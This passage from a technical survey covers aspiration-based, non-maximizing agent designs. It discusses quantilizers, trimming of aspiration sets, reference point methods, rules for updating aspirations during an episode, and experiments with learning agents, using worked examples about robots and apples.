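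The designers could exclude the ends by requiring a probability between 0.95 and 0.99 for the delivery and between 0.002 and 0.01 for the broken vase. But a robot that can always deliver the parcel without touching the vase would have to deliberately fail to deliver it on at least one trip in a hundred, and deliberately break the vase on at least one in five hundred.

Whether it makes sense to keep an aspiration set away from an end of the feasible range depends on what the agent has to do to get there. If most routes through the house don't go near the vase, the robot can have a probability of 0 of breaking it without doing anything extreme. If the robot always has some risk of breaking the vase, and can only reduce it from 0.002 to 0.001 by wrapping all the furniture in foam, it is sensible to accept a risk above the minimum. The boundary is harmless where many different policies reach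 it, as with the grid-world robot of Savas and colleagues, which could take many routes and still be certain to arrive.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to a maximizer. MIRI's announcement of the proposal, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximizer meant to make money on the stock market, whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash.

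A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the choices people usually make. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top share q of the distribution. If q is 10 percent, no action is more than ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If q is 100 percent, the quantilizer follows the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer among the actions that the base distribution includes.

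The shopping robot's five plans yield 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6 apples in expectation. If the base distribution makes all five equally likely and utility is the number of apples, the quantilizer's expected Total is 3 apples for q = 100 percent, 4.33 for 60 percent, 5 for 40 percent and 6 for 20 percent. With one metric, a quantilizer's return is in the interior unless its top share contains only the best plans or only the worst. Here it reaches the boundary when q is 20 percent or less.

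With several metrics, a quantilizer can reach the boundary even if it doesn't maximize its own utility function. Suppose utility in the five-action example is 2x₁ + x₂ and the base distribution is uniform. The two best actions are (6,6), with a utility of 18, and (6,0), with a utility of 12. For q = 40 percent, the quantilizer takes each of them half the time. Its expected utility is 15, three less than the maximum, but its return vector is (6,3), on the right side of the square, where the first metric is at its maximum.

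A quantilizer might be safe because it limits how far the policy may depart from the base distribution, which is valuable if that distribution is reasonably safe. The position of the return doesn't explain this safety. With q = 40 percent, the shopping robot gets 5 apples on average and follows the six-apple plan half the time, 2.5 times as often as under the base distribution. It could also average 5 apples by following that plan with probability 5/6 and otherwise staying at home. It would then follow the plan more than four times as often as under the base distribution, which exceeds the quantilizer's limit.

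A quantilizer's acceptable interval runs from some threshold up to the maximum, just like a satisficer's. But a quantilizer must also give every return in the interval some probability, which an aspiration set doesn't require. Dima and colleagues therefore don't count quantilization as a special case of their algorithm, though with one metric they can reproduce it by changing how the agent updates its interval. The SatisfIA team's overview, *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs*, raises a more basic objection, which is that quantilizers still need a proxy utility function to rank the actions, whereas the team wants to do without one.

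### Trimming the set

A direct way to keep an aspiration set E off the boundary is to intersect it with a smaller copy of the feasible region, with the same center c and only the points with a depth of at least δ. In the five-action example with δ = 0.2, the copy is the square from 0.6 to 5.4 in both metrics. The intersection reduces the aspiration square in the corner, which runs from 4 to 6, to the square from 4 to 5.4.

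No policy with a return in this copy is a maximizer, and we can calculate how far it falls short. Take any weights w, and let b be the highest weighted sum that any policy achieves. Every return vector x in the copy has

w·x ≤ b − δ(b − w·c).

The agent thus gives up at least a share δ of what a maximizer could gain over the center. For the first metric in the example, this is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. This loss matters if people want as much of that metric as possible, and it is similar to the reward an agent loses when Karwowski and colleagues' rule stops it early.

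Trimming leaves nothing if every acceptable point the agent can reach has a depth below δ. For a satisficer with a feasible range from 0 to 6 and δ = 0.2, this happens when the threshold is above 5.4. Sally's target of 9 disappears for any positive δ. Trimming is also hard to reconcile with strict limits on probabilities. If the delivery robot can achieve every combination of probabilities for the parcel and the vase, the center is at (0.5, 0.5), and staying inside the shrunken copy of the feasible region means the robot has to break the vase with a probability of at least δ/2. A limit of 0.01 on that probability then requires δ to be at most 0.02.

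When nothing is left, the designers have to decide whether the task or the margin is more important. If it is the task, the agent can look for the deepest acceptable point instead of insisting on a fixed depth. This is a linear program when E is a polytope. If the inequalities wᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ define the feasible region, the agent maximizes t over all x in E, subject to

wᵢ·x + t(bᵢ − wᵢ·c) ≤ bᵢ for every i.

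For a satisficer with a threshold of 5.7 and a range from 0 to 6, the solution is 5.7, with a depth of 0.1. If the margin matters more, the agent should decline the task and report that it cannot do it within the margin.

Trimming rules out maximizing but may still allow excess. In an orchard where the agent can harvest up to ten thousand apples, a satisficer with a threshold of ten and δ = 0.2 may still harvest nine thousand. An upper limit of twelve apples would restrict the harvest much more than a margin does.

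### When the agent becomes more capable

The feasible region grows when an agent gets better tools or learns new skills, because the agent can still do everything it could do before. A fixed target therefore can't get closer to the boundary, and it often ends up farther away. If an agent can pick at most six apples, a target of six makes it a maximizer. Once it has a ladder and can pick ten, the same target is four apples from the upper end.

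This doesn't help a satisficer without an upper limit, since its interval always extends to the new maximum. It also doesn't help when the target is at an end of the feasible range that doesn't move. For example, zero broken vases remains the minimum no matter how skilled the robot becomes.

Relative depth can fall even as the distance from the boundary grows. With a range from 0 to 6, a target of five apples is one apple from the nearest end and has depth 1/3. If the upper end rises to 60, the target is five apples from the nearest end, which is now the bottom, but its depth is only 1/6 because the range is ten times as wide. Trimming with δ = 0.2 would exclude every harvest below six apples, so it would treat a modest target of five as too extreme. A margin measured in apples avoids this, as does a margin that applies only at the upper end.

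### Dominated outcomes

Researchers in multi-criteria decision-making, the study of choices with several objectives, have long criticized targets that an agent can easily reach. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no feasible outcome dominates it. If more of every metric is better, no interior point is efficient, because the agent could increase all the metrics a little at once. In the five-action example, (6,6) is twice the center on both metrics.

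The criticism was originally aimed at goal programming, which Charnes and Cooper introduced in 1961. The user sets a target for each objective, and the method finds the feasible outcome with the smallest deviations from the targets. *Detection and Restoration of Pareto Inefficiency* (Jones and Tamiz, 2010) traces the method's philosophy to Simon's satisficing, although the calculation is an optimization. When the targets are attainable, the deviations are zero and the method stops, so "we receive exactly what we ask for even if we could get something better" (Ogryczak and Lahoda, 1992, *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*).

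They show that this can happen with unattainable targets too. In their example, the user wants to minimize two quantities, and the efficient outcomes form the line segment between (1,2) and (2,1). The user sets targets of 0 and 3. Goal programming returns (1,3), which misses the first target by 1 and hits the second exactly. But (1,2) is also feasible and has less of the second quantity. Goal programming doesn't return it because the method counts falling below the second target as a deviation.

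One repair is to check the solution afterwards. *A new approach for generating efficient solutions within the goal programming model* (2011) gives a test for efficiency and a way to replace an inefficient solution with an efficient one that dominates it. Ogryczak and Lahoda instead change the sign of one weight, so that doing better than a target counts as a gain. Their method first minimizes the worst weighted deviation and then, among tied outcomes, minimizes the sum of the deviations. With equal weights, (1,3) and (1,2) both have a worst deviation of 1, but their sums are 1 and 0, so the method selects (1,2). They proved that the result is efficient for any targets and positive weights, and that it misses a target only if no feasible outcome meets all of them.

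The changed sign comes from the reference point method of the decision theorist Andrzej Wierzbicki. His *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (1980) explains the method with a boss who sets targets and a staff that works out plans. If the targets are out of reach, the staff proposes a plan that comes as close as possible. If they are just attainable, it proposes a plan that matches them. If they are attainable with something to spare, it proposes an efficient plan that exceeds them.

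Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, gives a simple function that produces all three responses. For targets a₁, …, a_d, the staff maximizes

minᵢ (xᵢ − aᵢ) + ε Σᵢ (xᵢ − aᵢ),

where ε is a small positive number. In the triangle with corners (0,0), (6,0) and (0,6), the targets (1,2) are attainable with a total of 3 to spare. The function divides this equally and gives (2.5, 3.5). The targets (2,4) are already efficient and stay where they are. The targets (4,4) are out of reach, and the function gives (3,3), which misses both by 1. Its highest value is positive in the first of these cases, zero in the second and negative in the third, so it also tells the boss whether the targets were attainable.

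The ε term prevents waste when one metric has reached its limit. In a rectangle 6 wide and 3 high, with both targets at 1, every point between (3,3) and (6,3) has a smallest surplus of 2, and the ε term selects (6,3). Whether the surpluses are equal also depends on the units, so Wierzbicki suggests dividing each surplus by the distance from the target to the best feasible value. For the targets (1,2) in the triangle, this gives about (2.67, 3.33).

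### When more is not better

Dima and colleagues can reply that their metrics are not utilities, since they don't assume that increasing a metric is always desirable. This is a good answer for a room's temperature or for a household that needs exactly ten pieces of fruit. If people like 20 degrees best, a feasible 25 degrees doesn't dominate it.

Wierzbicki's theory allows for such cases. Besides objectives to maximize or minimize, it includes stabilized objectives, which should stay close to a given level. One outcome can dominate another only if it has the same values for all the stabilized objectives and is better on the rest. If every objective is stabilized, no outcome dominates any other, and the objection no longer applies.

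But the objection returns if even one metric has an agreed direction. Suppose the task specifies a temperature and an energy bill, and everyone wants a low bill. From any interior point, the agent could lower the bill a little without changing the temperature, so no interior point is efficient. Likewise, if the fruit basket must hold ten pieces, a basket for eight euros dominates the same basket for nine. The reply therefore protects an interior target completely only if none of the metrics has a direction that people agree on.

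Another reason to stay inside the boundary applies when more of every listed metric is better but the list is incomplete. For example, a lower energy bill may come from shutting off the ventilation, which the task doesn't mention. An outcome that dominates another on the listed metrics may therefore be worse overall. Wierzbicki's model rules this out by assuming that the boss and the staff see all the goals clearly and completely. It also assumes that the boss reads each plan before anyone carries it out and can change the targets, whereas an autonomous agent may act without such a check. Where both assumptions hold, an interior target mostly wastes resources. Where they fail, the loss can be worth accepting if the unlisted harms increase toward the boundary.

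Designers could also apply Wierzbicki's function to the smaller copy of the feasible region. In the triangle with δ = 0.2 and its center at (2,2), this lowers the maximum sum of the two metrics from 6 to 5.6. The targets (1,2) then lead to (2.3, 3.3), which is in the interior of the original region and only 0.2 below the efficient outcome in each metric. But the agent is maximizing again, over a slightly smaller set, and it will use any extreme behavior that helps it reach the edge of that set.

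## Rules for shrinking and moving the aspiration during an episode

An aspiration set that starts well inside the feasible region may not stay there, because the region changes after each action and each outcome, and the agent has to place a new set in it. Rules that guarantee the same expected Total can still differ in where they place the new set, how large they make it, and how much the final result depends on luck.

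Each rule should be consistent in expectation: what the agent receives in a step plus the aspiration it holds afterwards must average out to the aspiration it held before. Suppose the agent has chosen action a and has the single target x(a). If state s′ follows with probability P(s′) and changes the metrics by f(s′), the new targets x(s′) must satisfy

x(a) = Σ P(s′)(f(s′) + x(s′)).

The average of the actions' targets, weighted by the actions' probabilities, must equal the state's target. If the targets are sets, the weighted average of the new sets must lie inside the old set.

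Each new aspiration must also be feasible. When the episode ends, the only feasible future Total is zero, so the agent's last target is zero and it meets that target exactly. Working backwards from there shows that the expected Total equals the initial target.

### Subtracting what the agent has received

The most obvious rule is to reduce the agent's target by whatever it has just received. Dumas (2023) calls this a hard update in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, the full report on the internship project with Q-learning. The rule is consistent by construction, because the amount received and the new target always add up to the old target, but the new target may not be feasible.

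In an example from Dumas, the target is 10 and the first action leads to one of two branches with equal probability. On the first branch, the agent immediately receives 15. Its new target is −5, which it cannot reach, and it ends with 15. On the second, it receives 1, so its new target is 9, and it collects 9 more for a Total of 10. The expected Total is therefore 12.5 instead of 10. To average 10, the agent would have to end the second branch with a Total of 5, but the hard update does not depend on what could have happened on the other branch.

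In the pantry example, where a neighbor brings or takes an apple overnight, the agent that always ends with exactly three apples follows the hard update. This rule prevents luck from affecting the result as long as the target is far enough from both ends of the range.

Decision Transformers, neural networks that predict an action from the recent history and the return still to be collected, also use the hard update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the agent subtracts each reward from the remaining target before the network predicts the next action. The network may imitate mediocre behavior if the target is too low, while a target that is too high may be unlike anything in the training data.

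These networks can also choose badly when returns depend on chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a gambling task in which one action always pays 1 and two others pay random amounts. A network given a high target chooses a gamble, even after training on unlimited data, because the high returns in its data came from lucky gambles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof that this kind of training finds optimal policies only under stricter conditions than dynamic programming needs, including a nearly deterministic environment.

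### Clipping and rescaling by relative position

For a single metric, Heitzig's team uses one operation before the agent acts and another after it sees the outcome. Before acting, the agent clips its target to each action's range, which leaves the target unchanged if the action can produce it in expectation and otherwise moves it to the nearer end of the range. The agent then picks one action whose clipped target is at or below the original target and one whose clipped target is at or above it, and randomizes between them so that the clipped targets average to the original.

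After seeing the outcome, the agent rescales. It works out the target's relative position in the action's range,

λ = (target − lowest)/(highest − lowest),

and takes the point at the same fraction of the new state's range. This is consistent because the action's range is the average of the successors' ranges, each shifted by what the agent receives on the way. Points at the same fraction of those ranges therefore average to the point at that fraction of the action's range. The new target is also feasible, since λ is between 0 and 1.

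The shopping robot example shows both operations. Walking to the market allows an expected 3 to 6 apples, public transportation allows 2 to 4, and staying at home gives 0. The target is again 2.5 out of a possible 6, which clipping changes to 3 for walking, leaves at 2.5 for public transportation and changes to 0 for staying at home.

Suppose the robot picks walking and staying at home as its two candidates. It walks with probability 5/6 and otherwise stays, which gives an average of 2.5. If it walks, it arrives with a target of 3, the bottom of the market's range, so it has to buy a single pack. In general, once clipping has moved a target to an end of an action's range, rescaling keeps it at that end in every later state. The agent then has to minimize or maximize for the rest of the episode, because no other policy can meet the target.

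If the robot considers public transportation instead, it can choose that action with certainty, because the target of 2.5 is already in the action's range. The target's relative position in that range is 1/4. If the robot reaches the market, which happens with probability 2/3, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. Otherwise its new target is 0. The average is again 2.5. To meet the target of 3.75, the robot buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise.

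The second plan avoids minimizing at the market, but its result varies more. The robot brings home 0, 3 or 6 apples with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, so the standard deviation is about 2.1 apples. With the first plan, it brings home 3 apples with probability 5/6 and none otherwise, so the standard deviation is about 1.1. The first plan turns the agent into a minimizer, but buying one pack is not alarming.

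Designers can replace the two extreme reference policies with more moderate ones, which Dumas calls safety bounds, so that clipping does not lead to full minimization or maximization. Suppose the lower reference policy, when at the market, buys two packs a quarter of the time. The robot will then accept no target below 3.75 there. If its candidates are walking and staying at home, it walks with probability 2/3 and randomizes at the market. Its final results have the same probabilities as with public transportation, so the moderate bounds nearly double the standard deviation.

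Rescaling and subtracting differ only when chance affects an action's outcome. If an action has only one possible outcome, the new range is the old one shifted by what the agent received, so a target at the same relative position moves by exactly that amount. In the pantry example, suppose the agent picks two apples on the first day. It could still end with an expected 2 to 5 apples, so its target of 3 has relative position 1/3. On the second day it can pick 0 to 3, and rescaling gives it a target of 1 whatever the neighbor did. Its Total is therefore 2 or 4, whereas subtracting what it received would always give 3. Rescaling guarantees the right average for any feasible target, but it doesn't correct for luck within an episode.

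### Rescaling at every step

Instead of clipping, the agent could rescale before acting, so that each action's target has the same relative position as the state's. This has a drawback, as a small example shows, even though a target that starts in the middle would stay there, which may seem ideal for an agent that is supposed to avoid extremes.

Suppose an agent can buy one apple or none on each of two days, and its target is one apple. At the start, it can end with 0 to 2 apples. Buying nothing on the first day narrows this range to 0 to 1, and buying one narrows it to 1 to 2. Clipping the target to either range leaves it at 1, so the agent can take either action on the first day and the other on the second, and it always ends with exactly one apple.

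With rescaling, the targets for the two actions are 0.5 and 1.5, the midpoints of their ranges, so the agent has to toss a coin to average 1. On the second day its target is 0.5 whatever happened on the first, so it tosses again. It ends with 0, 1 or 2 apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

This problem gets worse in longer episodes. With 100 days and a target of 50, an agent that rescales at every step tosses a coin every day, so its Total has a standard deviation of 5. An agent that clips always ends with exactly 50, although near the end its target may reach the top or bottom of what is still possible. The agent that rescales keeps its aspiration central only by ignoring what it has already bought. The team's algorithm therefore clips before the action and rescales only after the outcome.

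### Moving a set with several metrics

With more than one metric, Dima and colleagues describe a target by its proportions in the reference simplex, meaning how much each reference policy contributes to it, because a single fraction can't describe where the target lies. Each reference policy has a corner in the action's simplex and another in the simplex of every possible successor. After the outcome, the new target is the point with the same proportions in the successor's simplex. With one metric, this is the same as rescaling, and it is consistent for the same reason.

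Moving a whole set is harder than moving a single point. With one metric, the agent can rescale both ends of an interval and the new intervals average to the old one, but with several metrics, moving every point of the set this way can break consistency. Suppose the aspiration set is a diamond with corners at (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1), and there are two equally likely successors. One successor's map doubles deviations from the center in the first metric and removes those in the second, and the other does the reverse. The two images of any single point still average to that point. But the diamond becomes a horizontal segment from −2 to 2 in one successor and a vertical one in the other. If the agent aims for the right end of the first segment and the top of the second, its average is (1,1), which is outside the diamond.

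Dima and colleagues therefore move only the set's center this way and place a copy of the set, with the same size and orientation, around each new center. The new centers average to the old center and the set is convex, so the copies average to the old set. If a copy sticks out of the successor's reference simplex, the agent shrinks it around its center until it fits. Shrinking the copies can only make their average smaller, so the result is still consistent. The agent can wait for the actual outcome and compute only that successor's set.

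The paper's supplement describes an alternative that clips the copy by cutting off the parts outside the simplex, which leaves a larger set than shrinking does. For example, suppose the feasible range for one metric starts at 0 and the copy runs from −0.9 to 1.1. Its center is 0.1, so shrinking leaves only the interval from 0 to 0.2, while clipping keeps everything from 0 to 1.1. Both intervals touch the boundary, but clipping moves the center to 0.55, which is farther inside.

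Clipping also changes the set's shape, and with d metrics each step can add up to d + 1 faces. This is harmless in two dimensions, where a square that gains three edges at each of ten steps ends up with 34 edges and 34 corners. In higher dimensions, the number of corners can grow much faster than the number of faces, and the agent has to find all of them again. Dima and colleagues expect clipping to be slower for this reason but have not analyzed its running time.

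The table compares what the rules do after an outcome.

| Rule | Position in the new region | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Hard update | Depends on what the agent received, possibly infeasible | Unchanged |
| Rescaling both ends (one metric) | Same relative position | Grows or shrinks with the range |
| Shift and shrink | Center keeps its proportions | Unchanged or smaller |
| Shift and clip | Center moves inward if the agent cuts off a part | Unchanged or smaller, but at least as large as with shrinking |

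### Giving a freely chosen action the highest probability

Before acting, the agent also has to divide its aspiration among the actions. The method of Dima and colleagues lets it choose one action by any criterion it likes and then adds others to keep the average right:

1. The agent picks a free candidate from all available actions, for example the one with the fewest side effects.
2. For each corner of the state's reference simplex, it picks another candidate whose own simplex meets the line from the center of the aspiration set to that corner. At least one such action always exists, because the reference policy for that corner takes one.
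3. It shifts a copy of the aspiration set into each candidate's simplex, shrinking the copy if necessary. The free candidate's copy moves toward the center of that action's simplex, and the others move toward their corners. Each copy moves only as far as it has to.
4. A linear program finds probabilities for the candidates. It makes the free candidate's probability as high as possible while keeping the average of all the copies inside the aspiration set.

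The linear program always has a solution because the corners surround the center of the aspiration set, so the agent can mix the candidates from step 2 in proportions that make their shifts cancel. With one metric, the agent mixes the free action with at most one counteracting action.

The size of the copies affects the result. For example, suppose that with one metric, the aspiration is the interval from 4 to 6. The free action allows expected values from 6 to 8, and the counteracting action allows 3 to 5.

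| Size of the copies | Free action | Counteracting action | Highest probability of the free action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 to 8 | 3 to 5 | 1/3 |
| Half | 6 to 7 | 4 to 5 | 1/2 |
| Single points | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Smaller copies help the agent now because they don't have to move as far to fit into an action's range, and because their average takes up less of the aspiration interval and so can be farther off center. If the agent shrinks them to single points, it can take its preferred action with certainty.

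Larger copies of the aspiration set leave the agent more choice in how to meet its aspiration. With a full-size copy, an agent that has taken the free action can do anything afterwards, since the whole range from 6 to 8 is acceptable. With a single point at 6, it has to minimize its return from then on. Dima and colleagues note that the agent is still guaranteed to meet its aspiration even if the sets shrink to points.

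Some criteria, such as whether an action leads to low variance, depend on what the agent will do afterwards, so evaluating them requires the probabilities of all its later actions rather than one sampled action at a time. This can require a separate linear program for every combination of candidates, up to 625 with five actions and two metrics. The supplement avoids this by first averaging the copies for each direction and then solving a single linear program.

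### A schedule for shrinking

The agent can balance present and future freedom by limiting the size of the copies at each step. Dima and colleagues suggest multiplying the set's width by at most

r = (1 − 1/T)^(1/d),

where T is the number of steps left and d the number of metrics. Multiplying the width by r multiplies the volume by r^d = 1 − 1/T. With T = 10 and d = 2, r is √0.9, or about 0.949, and the area falls by a tenth. At the next step T is 9, and the area falls by a ninth of what remains, which is again a tenth of the original area. If the schedule alone determines the size, the area falls by the same amount at every step.

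| Steps left | r | Area afterwards, share of the original | Width afterwards, share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.949 | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.894 | 40% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.707 | 10% | 32% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Because the set loses the same amount of volume at each step, its width shrinks slowly at first and fastest at the end. With two metrics, the set still has almost a third of its original width before the last step, when it shrinks to a point. With eight metrics, it still has three quarters, because a small reduction in every direction removes a lot of volume. The schedule only sets an upper limit on the set's size, and the agent has to shrink a copy further if it doesn't fit into an action's or a successor's simplex.

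Dima and colleagues illustrate the schedule with a video of one episode in a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the middle and has ten steps. At each step, it can move in one of four directions or stay. Each cell changes two metrics by random amounts fixed beforehand. The aspiration set starts as a square and shrinks smoothly to a point during the episode. The final point is still inside the original square, so in this run the actual Total, not just the expected one, met the aspiration.

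The guarantee does not ensure that the Total stays in the original set. It only requires the average aspiration over the agent's possible choices to stay in place. When the agent takes an action whose copy of the set has moved, its aspiration moves too, and over many steps these moves could add up and carry the Total outside. We can't tell from a single episode how often this happens.

### How a satisficer's interval leaves the boundary

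The same operations can turn a satisficer into an agent that is no longer allowed to maximize. Suppose the shopping robot can't walk and can only stay at home or take public transportation, which yields 2 to 4 apples in expectation. Its goal is at least 3 apples in expectation, so its aspiration interval runs from 3 to 4. That interval includes the maximum, so the maximizing plan is acceptable before the robot leaves the house.

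The interval's center, 3.5, is three quarters of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market, where the range is 3 to 6, the new center is 5.25. The interval keeps its width of 1, so it now runs from 4.75 to 5.75 and no longer includes 6. The robot therefore cannot buy two packs with certainty and has to buy them with a probability between about 0.58 and 0.92. If it had rescaled both ends instead, the interval would run from 4.5 to 6, and buying two packs with certainty would still be acceptable.

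Dima and colleagues attribute this effect to the difference in width between the two ranges. The range at the market is wider than the range of the action that led there, because the action's range averages over the chance of missing the market. The copied interval does not widen with the range, so it no longer touches the top. If an action has only one outcome, the ranges have the same width and the interval still touches the top.

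The shrinking schedule can have the same effect even without chance. With one metric and ten steps left, it shrinks the interval [4, 6] to [4.1, 5.9], provided the action's range includes it. From then on, the agent can't maximize, although its original instructions allowed it to. However, this protection depends on the update rule, not on the task, and begins only after the first action.

### Experiments with learning agents

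Everything so far assumes that the agent knows its feasible ranges. Dumas tested what happens when it has to learn them, using deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. The experiments covered three environments: repeated choices among slot machines, a boat race on a small grid, and an empty room with a goal in one corner. The results are averages over ten training runs.

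The simplest agent had no overall target. In every state, it aimed for a value a fixed fraction λ of the way from that of its lowest-valued action to that of its highest-valued one. It is a maximizer when λ = 1 and a minimizer when λ = 0. If actions affect only the reward and not the next state, as with the slot machines, the expected return is a linear function of λ, but in other environments it may not be. Dumas describes an agent that moves on to a second state with probability λ and collects 20λ there on average, so its expected return is 20λ². For λ = 1/2 this is 5, a quarter of the maximum rather than half.

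In the experiments, return was linear in λ for the slot machines and appeared quadratic for the boat race. The curve for the empty room also looked quadratic, but it was noisy and dropped at λ = 1, where the underlying learning method was unstable. A designer therefore can't predict how moderate the return will be from a moderate choice of λ. To hit a target return, the agent has to carry the target from step to step.

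Dumas compared two rules for updating the aspiration, the hard update and rescaling, and blended them using a setting ρ that ran from 0 (hard update) to 1 (rescaling). Another setting, μ, smoothed the changes in relative position between steps. For each combination of ρ and μ, Dumas measured how far the average returns were from ten targets. A small ρ was crucial for good results, while μ had no clear effect. The hard update was more stable than rescaling, despite its weakness in theory.

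The explanation is that the value estimates were too low early in training. Suppose an agent can collect 0 or 1 in each of ten rounds but estimates every total at half its true value. A target of 5 then looks like the maximum. With rescaling, the target stays at the top of the estimated range, so the agent collects in every round and ends with 10. With the hard update, the target falls by 1 each time the agent collects, so it stops once it has 5. The hard update can make up for wrong estimates because it uses real rewards, whereas rescaling depends on the estimates alone. Rescaling also needs estimates for both ends of the range and for the agent's own policy, all of which were changing together in these experiments.

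Dumas tested this explanation with a version that learned the two ends separately, using fixed values of λ for each. After 100,000 training steps, both policies had settled, but the value estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling performed as well as the hard update on the slot machines and in the boat race, while the hard update's results had barely changed. This supports the view that rescaling fails because of inaccurate estimates rather than the rule itself.

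The new version did poorly in the empty room. The policy for the lower end seemed to stay in the top left corner while the policy for the upper end went to the exit, so the two may have learned about different parts of the room. Dumas offers this as an untested explanation and suggests training both policies on the states that the combined agent visits.

### Later work

The code for the 2024 planning algorithm is public as *Code for ADT2024 paper* (2024). Dima and colleagues write that an agent could learn the reference policies instead of calculating them, and that preliminary experiments with one metric suggest this is workable. The SatisfIA project page lists several members who work on deep reinforcement learning but gives no new results.

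Related work returns to objective functions. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describe a robot that tends to increase people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The robot maximizes this ability only softly, and it has no aspiration to carry from one step to the next.

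Other researchers use targets to maximize or to learn faster. *R2L* (2025) maximizes the probability that the return exceeds a threshold, and includes the return still needed in the state description, much as a hard update would. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi, 2024) adjusts how much an agent explores based on how close it is to its aspiration level.

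Work on Decision Transformers has come closer to the original aim. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) tries to minimize the average distance between the target and the actual return. This is stricter than matching the target on average, which an agent can do by randomizing between returns far above and far below it.

Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, combine the hard update with a check on each action. Their system, Doctor, generates candidate actions for several targets near the requested one, estimates each action's value, and takes the action whose estimate is closest to the requested target. They prove that the error in a single decision is at most the gap between the target and the closest true value among the candidates, plus twice the largest error in the estimates.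 They also expect smaller errors over a whole episode, but can't guarantee this because of chance and accumulated errors.

In three simulated walking and running tasks, the check reduced the average distance from the target from 26.2 to 16.2, from 12.9 to 10.4, and from 28.6 to 12.0. Low targets can still be hard to hit. In a maze, a target of 80 led to a return of 80.2, but a target of 10 led to 37.8.

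In the analysis by Pei and colleagues, an action's value assumes the best possible continuation. The system therefore chooses the action whose highest reachable return is closest to the target, which pushes the target toward the top of the remaining range. For example, an agent with exact values that could buy one apple a day for ten days, with a target of three apples, would buy nothing for seven days and then have to buy one on each of the last three.

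## Why keeping aspirations central can still produce extreme actions

Clipping and rescaling determine which target the agent holds after each possible action, but not which action it takes. The SatisfIA team considered having the agent choose actions that keep its target near the middle of what is still feasible, hoping that this would also make its behavior moderate. In the team's example, an agent following this rule takes the largest possible action on each of the first two days, although small steps would also have reached its target.

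### Fourteen apples in seven days

An agent has a week to increase its stock of apples by 14. Each day it can harvest up to six apples or eat up to six, so its Total can be anything from −42 to 42. The target is two thirds of the way up this range, well inside it. Outcomes are deterministic, so each new target is the old one minus that day's change in stock.

On the first day, the agent can take any of its 13 possible actions and still reach the target of 14, because the six remaining days allow a change of up to 36 apples in either direction. Clipping therefore leaves the target at 14 for every action, so the agent needs a further criterion to choose among them.

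The team first tried a penalty on extreme aspirations. If λ is the relative position of an action's target in that action's range, the penalty is 4(λ − 1/2)², which is 0 in the middle of the range and 1 at either end. After a change of a apples on the first day, the Total can end up anywhere from a − 36 to a + 36. The middle of this range is a, so the penalty is ((14 − a)/36)². This is 0.15 for idling, 0.11 for harvesting two apples and 0.05 for harvesting six. The agent harvests six because that brings the middle of the range closest to the target of 14. On the second day its target is 8, and it harvests six again for the same reason. On the third day it harvests the last two apples, then does nothing for four days.

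The team next tried penalizing extreme daily changes. The formula is the same, but λ is now the position of the day's change, a, between −6 and 6, so the penalty is (a/6)². Idling has no penalty, and the agent idles for four days. If it also idled on the fifth day, it could harvest at most 12 more apples. Its two candidates that day are idling, with a clipped target of 12, and harvesting two apples, with a target of 14. The second matches the current target exactly, so the agent chooses it with certainty. It then has to harvest six apples on each of the last two days.

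If the two penalties are added, the agent still leaves nearly two thirds of the work to the last two days. The team calculates that it harvests 6, 4, 2 and 1 apples on the first four days and the last apple some time in the remaining three. But they compare (14 − a)² + a² for different harvests a, which leaves out the divisors in their own definitions. With the divisors, the sum on the first day is (14 − a)²/1296 + a²/36. This is 0.151 for idling and 0.158 for harvesting one apple, so the agent starts by idling. Over the week, it harvests 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 apples, then four and five in either order, so it never harvests six in a day.

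### Two apples a day

Neither penalty, nor their sum, leads to the obvious plan of harvesting two apples every day. This plan meets the goal exactly and never uses more than a third of the agent's daily capacity. Under this plan, the target falls from 14 to 12, then 10, and so on, while the feasible range shrinks in the same proportion, so the target is still two thirds of the way up the range every morning.

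An agent can find this plan by rescaling its target into each action's range and picking the action whose rescaled target equals the current one. On the first day, the point two thirds of the way from a − 36 to a + 36 is a + 12, which equals the current target of 14 only if a = 2. On the second day, the rescaled target is a + 10 and the current one is 12, so a is 2 again, as it is on every later day. The SatisfIA team did not make this calculation. It considered rescaling before the action only as a way to set targets, and rejected it because it adds variance.

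Rescaling adds no variance here because one action matches the target exactly, so the agent needn't randomize. If the target were 15, the agent would need an average of 15/7 apples a day. It would have to randomize between two and three every day, and its Total would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 apples. The agent could avoid this by using the rescaled targets only to pick the closest action and then carrying the clipped target forward. It would harvest two apples on each of the first five days, then two and three in either order on the last two days, for a Total of exactly 15.

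The method gives an even plan here because every day offers the same range and today's harvest doesn't affect what the agent can do tomorrow. When actions have lasting effects, the matching action may not be gentle.

### How far a lack of foresight explains the failures

The team attributes the extreme actions to its penalties, which account for only the next step. This explains why the agent procrastinates. If it added up the daily-change penalty over the whole week, the total would be 2.11 for idling first and 0.78 for harvesting two apples a day. No plan that reaches 14 apples has a lower total, because a sum of squares with a fixed total is smallest when all the terms are equal.

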